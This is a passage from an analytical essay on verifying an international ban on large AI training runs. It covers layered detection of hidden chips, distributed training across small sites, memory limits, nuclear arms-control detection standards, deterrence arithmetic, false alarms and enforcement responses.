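### The six layers as a system

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms that together cover all four ways of cheating. In principle, any of their six layers could verify a treaty alone. The table shows what each would observe, how it would deal with hidden chips, and what it still lacks.

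| Layer | What it observes | How it covers hidden chips | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code and data on the chip | Chips refuse to run forbidden work | Secure, open designs in leading chips, and a way to check finished chips against them |
| Network monitors | Data passing between chips | Tamper-proof servers refuse to run forbidden work | Suitable monitors, analysis methods and jointly secured computers |
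| Sensors and replay | Power use and other physical signals, plus repeated samples of work | Inspectors track chips from factory to disposal | Sensors, models of expected power use, tests for faked records and sealed enclosures |
| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to report | Staff report the site | Protection, rewards and regular meetings with inspectors |
| Interviews | What staff let slip | Staff contradict one another | Agreed limits on the questions |
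| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Agencies find the site | Sources and access in the right places |

The first three layers would take years and a lot of money. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. The sensor layer might need a device for every chip if the verifier wants small margins of error, or one for every rack if it accepts larger ones. Baker and colleagues list no engineering problems for the other three layers, partly because their study was unclassified.

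Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". That seems fair for cheating at a declared site, where a chip's own record, a network monitor and a power meter each track the same work in a different way, but it is less convincing for hidden chips. A chip or server that refuses forbidden work is useful only if the state obtained it after manufacturers added that feature. The verifier has to find older ones some other way, so for existing chips all three technical layers depend on the same inventory.

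Counting that inventory as one layer leaves four chances to find a hidden site. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, together they would catch 76% of violations. But the three human layers overlap too. A small team of loyal, closely watched staff is less likely to produce a whistleblower, prepares better for interviews and gives foreign agencies fewer people to recruit. If these three layers always succeeded or failed together, there would be only two independent chances, and detection would fall to 51%. If 30% per layer is right, the actual detection rate is probably between 51% and 76%.

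Dependence between layers can also help the verifier. To defeat a technical layer, a state needs people to find flaws, open chips or alter a design, and each of them could talk. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because the usual process requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Suppose the three human layers each have a 30% chance of exposing an ordinary secret project, for a combined chance of 66%. If tampering requires enough extra staff to raise each chance to 40%, the combined chance rises to 78%.

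Even a measure that a state can definitely evade may therefore be worth having. Baker and colleagues list 15 supplementary measures of this kind, including satellite images, financial audits and security cameras. A state can hide from satellites by building underground, but that takes more money and more accomplices than building above ground.

### Training across many small sites

The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty covers distant chips that are networked together, so the treaty already forbids training across many small sites. But if inspectors found one such site, its owner could deny that it was connected to any others.

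MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a blog post from 9 April, described a simulation of this kind of cheating and proposed a change to the draft. The full report, Rahman's study cited earlier, came out in May. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists it among six papers for a conference workshop in July.

Rahman assumes that each site stays within the 16-chip limit, has an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection and can train for about two years. The sites share compressed updates only occasionally, as the racks did in the method described earlier. The simulation starts from the raw number of operations and applies two reductions:

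useful computation = raw computation × η × χ

The first, η, covers losses from training separate copies of the model. The copies drift apart between updates, which wastes 2% to 10% of the work, and compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Averaging updates from many copies wastes the most, between 10% and 85%. The second, χ, covers the loss from using a model small enough to fit in each site's memory. A small model gains less and less from further training, so the state could have reached the same quality with less computation by training a larger one. Sites can instead split one large model between them, but they must then send intermediate results over the internet.

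The table lists the cheapest set-ups Rahman found. The first column shows computation after subtracting the losses from distributed training, and the fourth also accounts for the limit on model size.

| Size of run (operations) | Sites | Hardware cost | Single-site run of equal quality | Memory per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,280 GB |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2,304 GB |
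| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4,000 GB |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1,280 GB |

Two sites are enough to break the MIRI limit, but larger runs quickly become wasteful. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 costs more than 120 times as much and yields about three times as much effective computation. The $3.8 billion network would produce roughly the equivalent of GPT-4. Rahman concludes that scattered sites could match current frontier models, but his quality adjustment suggests that they would fall well short. He considers that adjustment too harsh for models trained somewhat longer than the ideal, as most commercial models are, but the model in the largest run receives 51 times the ideal amount of training for its size.

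The results for large runs are extrapolations. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the MIRI limit. For networks that split one model across sites, more cautious assumptions cut the useful computation at 2,000 sites by about half. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* also notes that several companies have trained models over the internet, but that the approach has lagged in practice.

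### What a memory limit adds

The draft measured a site only by its computing speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. A cheat could use them to train a much larger model at each site without registering. MIRI therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. This would cut the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

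According to the April post, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. The full report also gives the fivefold figure but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 operations. The fivefold and 50% figures can't describe the same comparison. A site with 16 H100s costs about $0.8 million in Rahman's model, so five times 34 sites would cost about $137 million, more than four times the original $31 million. The 50% probably refers to doing the same amount of computation, and the fivefold increase to training an equally good model, which is how the full report words it.

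For a state with tens of billions to spend, the number of sites probably matters more than any of these costs. An increase from $31 million to $62 million would be negligible for a great power, but going from 34 sites to 170 means five times as many buildings, deliveries and technicians that could give the project away. If each site has a 1% chance of exposure during the run, and finding one exposes the whole network, the chance of discovery rises from 29% to 82%.

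That calculation assumes that the risks at different sites are independent and that one site is enough to reveal the rest. A state could weaken the first assumption by having its security service protect every site, and the second by routing traffic through intermediaries so that no site's records led to another. Some recent training methods also keep working when sites drop out, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the sites in a suspected network at once.

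The memory limit also has gaps. In Rahman's results, the cheapest set-ups for 10^24 and 10^26 operations already use sites with 16 H100s and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the new rule would not make either more expensive. For a run of 10^25 operations, a faster connection can offset the rule. At 300 megabits a second, the cheapest set-up needs only 23 sites, costs $18.6 million and complies with the limit, although its model would be somewhat worse. Rahman thinks governments could not realistically keep a cheater from getting fast internet connections.

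If the memory limit is not enough, Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the maximum size of unregistered sites, though this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so halving the limit would make it exactly one such server. Anything lower would require ordinary research groups to register.

Rahman also rates other countermeasures against states, giving a medium rating to a chip registry with location reports, the memory limit and short-notice inspections, and a low one to whistleblower programmes. He argues that together they would make scattered training detectable again, though none would defeat a determined state alone. But he gives no probabilities with the ratings, so nobody can calculate how effective the combination would be. Some of the measures also work in sequence, which reduces their combined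 value. For example, inspectors need an address before they can visit a suspected site. If intelligence has a 30% chance of supplying one, and inspectors then have an 80% chance of proving a violation, the two together succeed 24% of the time.

The rule about alternative routes further reduces the memory limit's value. A great power would scatter its chips only if it could not hide them in one place, and a verifier may be unable to rule out a single hidden site with 10,000 or more chips. A state with such a site would avoid all the losses in Rahman's simulation. The memory limit is still worth having because it places little burden on honest users and closes an easy option for companies and small states, but it would not raise the cost factor for a state with an easier route.

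### Do many weak layers give false confidence?

A sceptic could say that calculating a combined detection rate makes guesses look like measurements. The 30% rate used here for each layer is illustrative, and no published test supports any figure for a complete layer. If the true rate were 10%, six independent layers would catch 47% of violations instead of 88%. A government that believed the higher number might give up its own safeguards in return for a treaty that a rival could break with about an even chance of escaping detection. Officials may also find it easier to announce a seventh layer than to check whether the first six share a flaw.

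This objection is sound as long as the layers remain untested. Testing each layer separately would answer only part of it, because those tests wouldn't measure how often the layers fail together. Wasil and colleagues call for exercises in which teams try to defeat a whole verification regime. In such an exercise, the attackers would play the host state, choose their own route and face every layer at once.

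Suppose the testers staged 60 violations. If six layers each caught 30% independently, about 7 violations should escape all six. If the common cause described earlier disabled every layer a fifth of the time, about 18 would escape. A difference that large would be hard to explain by chance. The testers could then trace the escapes to their cause, which might be a shared processor, an incomplete inventory or an official who sees too much.

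Baker and colleagues would start with pilot projects, then bring in the best available attackers, such as intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition, and only then begin mass production. This would be a big change from current practice. Hardware security researchers told them that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Even companies that pay outsiders to report flaws seldom offer more than $100,000, whereas RAND allows $1 billion for a top state operation.

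Tests can't prove that a system is secure, because a state may have more time, money and secret knowledge than any test team. The most skilled attackers also have a reason to hide what they find, since an intelligence agency that discovered how to fool the monitors could keep the method for its own government's use. Each side therefore needs its own team to test the equipment that monitors its rival, and independent researchers need to test it in public.

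Until such results exist, a cautious verifier should count layers that share a supplier, an inventory or a group of staff as a single layer. For hidden chips, that means assuming the 51% figure from the example above.

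## How likely and how early must detection be to deter a state?

A 51% chance of exposure would deter only some governments, and it would do little good if exposure came a year after the state had finished its model. Arms controllers have debated for decades how likely and how early detection must be, and a training ban could borrow some of their standards.

### Standards from nuclear arms control

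Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, gave the best-known test while advising the Reagan administration in the 1980s. He considered verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Under this test, verification can miss small violations and need not provide certainty. But it must leave enough time to respond, so a method that found every violation a year too late would fail.

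Nitze's test contains no numbers, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to choose some to decide how often to visit nuclear plants and how much to measure there. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The probabilities and deadlines in the table come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, which has since been replaced. The last column lists suggested AI counterparts, none of which are official.

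| Standard | IAEA value | Possible counterpart for a training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | The smallest run that could produce a dangerous model; proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations |
| Conversion time | 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal; 1–3 months for the same materials in used reactor fuel; 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium | Length of the run; with 10,000 H100s, about 2 days for 10^24 operations and 234 days for 10^26 |
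| Deadline for detection | 1 month for material that could go straight into a bomb, 3 months if it is still in used fuel, 1 year for other material | Length of the run, minus the time other states need to respond |
| Chance of detection | 90% ("high") or 20% ("low") | Chance of catching one run of the chosen size before the deadline |
| False alarms | 5% or less | Chance of wrongly flagging an honest site at each check |

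The IAEA now sets detection targets that combine a quantity, a probability and a period, such as a required chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given time. An AI version might require a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its start. Leaving out any of the three would make the target meaningless, since almost any system can be said to have a 90% chance of catching a large enough run eventually.

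The size is the hardest part to set because dangerous training runs keep getting smaller as methods improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as today.

The nuclear deadlines allow for some delay. Converting plutonium metal into bomb parts takes seven to ten days, but the 2001 goal for detecting its diversion was one month, so a state could finish the parts about three weeks before inspectors noticed. It would still have to assemble the bomb. A trained model needs no assembly and can be copied to other sites immediately, so a training ban has less room for late detection.

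The IAEA's probabilities also apply only to accounting for declared material, which inspectors check by sampling, as in the search for altered chips described earlier. If 10,000 of 2 million declared chips had disappeared, inspectors would need to look for about 460 chips, chosen at random, to have a 90% chance of noticing. They would need to look for only 45 to have a 20% chance. Inspectors can therefore meet a high standard for declared chips with few checks, but sampling doesn't help them find chips that the state never declared.

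### The inspection game

Detection deters only if it has bad consequences for the violator. Fred Ikle argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that a potential violator will ignore the risk of detection unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Ikle was then a strategist at RAND and later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

A very simple game puts this argument into numbers. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the verifier catches it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and staying honest is worth zero. Cheating therefore stops paying when

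p > G/(G + L)

If L is 20 and G is 5, a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter the state. If G is 50, the chance must be above 71%. A treaty with a 51% chance of detection would deter only the state with the smaller gain.

The penalty matters as much as the detection rate. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), the defence analyst Brad Roberts recalls Iklé's distinction between restorative and punitive responses. A restorative response only brings back the military situation that would have existed without the treaty. A cheat who expects nothing worse can think, in Iklé's words, "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the game, L is then zero and the threshold rises to 100%, so any chance of escaping detection makes cheating worthwhile. If the United States responded to a secret Chinese training run only by resuming its own training, China would have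 little to fear from exposure.

The formula also assumes that a state loses its whole gain when the verifier catches it. This is reasonable if inspectors stop a run halfway, but not if they find out after the state has copied the finished model. If the state keeps a fraction k of its gain, the threshold becomes

p > G/((1 − k)G + L)

If the gain from cheating (G) is 50, the loss from being caught (L) is 20, and the state keeps the whole gain, cheating is worth 30 even when detection is certain. Other states would have to take away more than 60% of the gain before any detection rate could deter cheating. Nitze's demand for detection in time to respond follows the same logic, because an early response reduces k, the share of the gain that the cheater keeps.

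These numbers are useful for comparing cases but are not predictions. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", although it expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect. Also, p is the chance of detection as the host state's leaders see it. They know, or believe they know, how well they have hidden the project, and may be far more confident of escaping detection than the verifier's engineers would be in their place.

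### When the prize looks decisive

Most arms control treaties cover weapons that would give a cheating state an advantage, but not a decisive one. Some strategists think advanced AI could give a state a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI gives it such an advantage that its rivals are at its mercy. The paper says the first state to gain this monopoly might stay ahead for years or indefinitely.

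The probability of detection needed to deter a state can depend heavily on how likely its leaders think a secret run is to produce decisive power. Suppose a state values decisive power at 1,000 and would lose 20 if the verifier caught it. If its leaders give a secret run a 0.5% chance of producing decisive power, the expected gain is 5 and the threshold is 20%. If they raise their estimate to 5%, the threshold is 71%, and at 50% it is 96%. A few impressive laboratory results could therefore be enough to stop a treaty from deterring the state, even if the inspections stayed the same.

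In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks that the United States and China might agree to monitoring for the sake of mutual warning if neither could be sure that a temporary lead would last. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to give its rival warning.

Weak verification also feeds the fear, described earlier, that a rival is already cheating. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the lead author of the six-layer proposal, lists this among the ways a weak system encourages violations. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that its rival has a secret programme, and would lose 100 if the rival had one and it did not. Its expected gain from cheating then rises by 10. If that gain was 5, it becomes 15, and the chance of detection needed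 to deter the government rises from 20% to 43%.

However, if governments believe AI will be decisive, the penalty for cheating should rise too. A government that expects to end up at a rival's mercy will sacrifice much more to stop that rival than one that fears losing some exports. If L rose to 500 along with G, the threshold would return to 50%. Deterrence could therefore still work, but only with threats severe enough to be dangerous in themselves.

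### Slower runs are easier to catch

Raising the cost of cheating also raises the chance of detection, if the state pays the cost in time. When a secret project has the same chance h of exposure every month, the chance that it comes to light within t months is

1 − (1 − h)^t

If the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a run each month, it catches a one-month run 10% of the time and a ten-month run 65% of the time. With 5% of chips hidden, monitoring can impose a cost factor of at most about 20, which could stretch a one-month run to 20 months.

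| Chance of exposure each month | 1-month run | 10-month run | 20-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 88% |

If the verifier has a 10% chance of detecting a run each month, the cumulative chance of detection takes about 12 months to pass the 71% threshold. At 1% a month, it takes more than ten years. Slowing a run therefore does little for deterrence unless the verifier has a reasonable chance of noticing it each month.

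Under Nitze's test, a discovery counts only if it leaves other states enough time to act. Daley says that a system that finds a run only after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". If a run lasts t months and other states need r months to respond, they must discover it in the first t − r months to stop it. A two-month response time lowers the chance of useful warning from 65% to 57% for a ten-month run, and to zero for a one-month run.

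Preparation can give the verifier more time to detect cheating. If building and equipping a secret site takes 18 months, with the same 10% monthly risk of detection, a one-month run there has an 86% chance of being detected before it ends. But a state that had set up its site before the treaty would avoid most of that risk, as would one that cheated inside a declared data centre. A state with enough hidden chips could also train quickly, since 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in 23 days.

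The formula also overstates the chance of detection over long periods, because a project that has stayed hidden for nine months is probably well hidden. Suppose half of all secret projects have a 20% monthly chance of exposure and the other half have none. The average chance in the first month is still 10%, but the verifier finds only 45% of the projects over ten months. It can never find more than half, however long it waits.

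### Three inspections or seven

Even if experts agreed on all these probabilities, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. According to Daley, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

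Both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and the Soviet side also had to weigh the risk of espionage. Seismology could not have settled the right number, because it depends on how much a secret test is worth to the state conducting it. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 20% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. In the inspection game with a penalty of 20, three inspections would be just enough to deter a state that gained 5 from testing, but even seven would be too few to deter one that gained 50.

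Opponents of the nuclear test ban also used real technical doubts. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that opponents assumed this method would work well and argued that any chance of evasion was reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard the method would be to carry out. The foreword to physicist Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification similarly observes that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Krass himself concluded in the book, written for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough and that states have to negotiate it for each agreement.

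A training ban would invite the same dispute, because an opponent could always describe a smaller run, a better-hidden site or a more efficient training method that inspectors might miss. Daley expects a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves more doubt, and domestic critics use the doubt to demand still more access. He suggests that American and Chinese experts test monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. The scientists who developed the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban did this successfully, but it took them two decades.

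Joint tests could narrow the disagreement by showing, for example, that a method catches 60% of runs rather than 20% or 95%. Each government would still have to judge whether 60% was enough.

### False alarms

A verifier can nearly always catch more violations by treating weaker evidence as suspicious, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose the verifier can estimate the undeclared computing at a site with a standard error of 1% of the site's capacity, and the host state is secretly using 2%. If the verifier accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the IAEA's old upper limit, it will detect the secret work 64% of the time. If it accepts only 1%, the example given in the IAEA's 2022 glossary, it will detect the work 37% of the time.

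With 500 declared data centres checked monthly, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 60 false alarms a year. If one of the 500 were cheating in the way just described, any given alarm would have only a 7% chance of coming from that site. A government that imposed sanctions after a single alarm would therefore nearly always punish an honest operator.

Follow-up inspections can greatly increase confidence that an alarm is real. If inspectors find evidence at 80% of guilty sites and wrongly find it at 1% of innocent ones, an alarm followed by an inspection that finds evidence has an 86% chance of being a real violation. This assumes that false alarms and false inspection findings are independent, which they would not be if the same misleading records caused both. Inspections also take time, and if confirming an alarm takes a month, a state could finish a two-day training run long before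 then.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to behave. If an honest state has a chance a of suffering the penalty by mistake, the threshold in the game becomes

p > (G + aL)/(G + L)

For a gain of 5 and a penalty of 20, a 20% chance of mistakenly punishing an honest state raises the probability of detection needed to deter cheating from 20% to 36%. SIPRI's book points out that verification is meant to build confidence as well as to deter, and that the two aims can conflict. A system that produces frequent false alarms may deter cheating while convincing honest states that the treaty is failing.

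The IAEA handles doubtful evidence in stages. Under its 2001 definitions, a discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors see. If it involves at least a significant quantity of nuclear material and inspectors cannot explain it, it becomes a possible anomaly. Refusing inspectors access and tampering with seals can also count as anomalies. A similar rule would be valuable in an AI treaty. It could let a government with real military secrets refuse a particular visit but require it to resolve the doubt another way by a fixed date.

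When a seal on nuclear material breaks by accident, inspectors can measure the material again and close the matter if none is missing. AI inspectors could not go back and measure what a chip had computed, so if the records were missing or damaged, an innocent host state might be unable to prove that it had complied. Spare copies of the records, controlled jointly by both sides, would therefore protect honest states as well as the verifier.

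### From a finding to a response

The mildest response to suspicion is a challenge inspection. Nuclear inspectors have visited suspect sites far more often under the IAEA's stronger agreements, where Baker says such visits are politically much easier. He also finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of the three kinds of nuclear treaty he studied, though several weaker predecessors missed serious violations. That record is encouraging about detection, but it too leaves out any violations that are still secret.

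The record on deterrence is worse. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that treaties had failed to deter Soviet violations, many of them militarily significant in its view, and gave the SS-25 missile as a leading example. Heritage, a conservative think tank, was hostile to much of the arms control of the time. But a later working paper for Deep Cuts, a more sympathetic group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, also calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

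The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how slowly a response can develop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States began raising concerns about a Russian missile in 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied any violation. The United States called a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission in October 2016. By the time it published the missile's Russian designation in late 2017, Russia was deploying the missile. A response that took four years would come too late to stop a training run that took four months.

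Part of the delay in such cases comes from the need to persuade other countries. Roberts describes how American allies came to doubt Washington's evidence after Washington failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Asia. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to dispute evidence than to join in punishing a violator. States that the violation does not threaten are especially reluctant to join. With AI, more governments might feel threatened, but few could check the evidence for themselves.

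Sanctions can work. Roberts reports that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to change North Korea's decisions in the 1990s. But Ikle expected them to restrain cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and a state that hopes for decisive power is adventurous. Daley proposes that the parties agree beforehand on graduated consequences, starting with measures such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets.

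Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a harsher threat. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival making a bid for dominance, and that fear of this already restrains both great powers. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of escalation begins with espionage, followed by covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

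Sabotage has an advantage over sanctions in the inspection game because it can take away the gain from cheating as well as add a penalty. It might therefore deter a government that would accept any sanctions in exchange for the model. Hendrycks and colleagues also think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them avoid attacking data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

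But a saboteur has to know where the run is and act before it ends. A hidden site is safe until someone finds it, and after the run the state can keep copies of the model in places nobody can identify. A mistaken attack would also be far more serious than mistaken sanctions. If governments attacked sites in a nuclear-armed country whenever the evidence reached the 86% in the earlier example, about one attack in seven would hit a compliant site. The threat of sabotage is most credible against huge, visible and lengthy projects, which are also the easiest for inspectors to find.

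### If leaders explain the evidence away

A sceptic could expect the treaty to fail even if the instruments work, because somebody has to decide what a reading means. A president whose summit depended on good relations with Beijing would be tempted to call an anomaly a calibration error. Officials who approved the monitoring system would not want to report a violation they had promised could not happen. Ikle made a version of this argument in 1961, warning that the injured country might not want to endanger more promising long-term policies over a violation that had already taken place.

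Doubt about whether leaders would act on a detection could greatly weaken deterrence. If the verifier has a 90% chance of detecting a run but leaders have only a 50% chance of acting on the finding, a cheating state faces a 45% chance of punishment. Perfect detection would raise that to only 50%, still well below the 71% threshold.

A treaty could make the early steps automatic by requiring extra inspections within days of an unexplained anomaly, without a vote or an accusation that the host state is cheating. The MIRI draft would not guarantee this, because the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. Governments would find automatic sanctions much harder to accept, and no sensible government would agree to automatic sabotage.

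Plan A instead proposes placing each country's newest computers where the other side can reach them. If the agreement broke down, neither would need a long sanctions campaign to deprive the other of its advantage. This shortens the response, but the same leaders must still decide whether to respond, and it does nothing about chips that are already hidden.

Separate American and Chinese monitoring and independent experts with access to the evidence would each make a finding harder to suppress. Leaders also face pressure to exaggerate evidence of cheating. The 1963 dispute shows that opponents of a treaty can exaggerate doubts as readily as its supporters can dismiss them. A president who wanted to leave a training ban could treat an ordinary false alarm as proof of cheating. Agreeing in advance on what counts as an anomaly would somewhat restrain both leaders who want to dismiss evidence and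 those who want to exaggerate it.

I find the sceptic's objection persuasive for severe responses and less so for mild ones. Governments have also barely studied the problem. George Perkovich and James Acton consider enforcement a greater challenge than verification in their discussion of nuclear abolition (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). They note that nuclear-armed states are more willing to commission studies of verification than to have officials examine the politics. Governments could begin with exercises in which officials receive a staged finding and must decide how to respond. These would at least show how many weeks officials need, which designers of inspection systems now have to guess.
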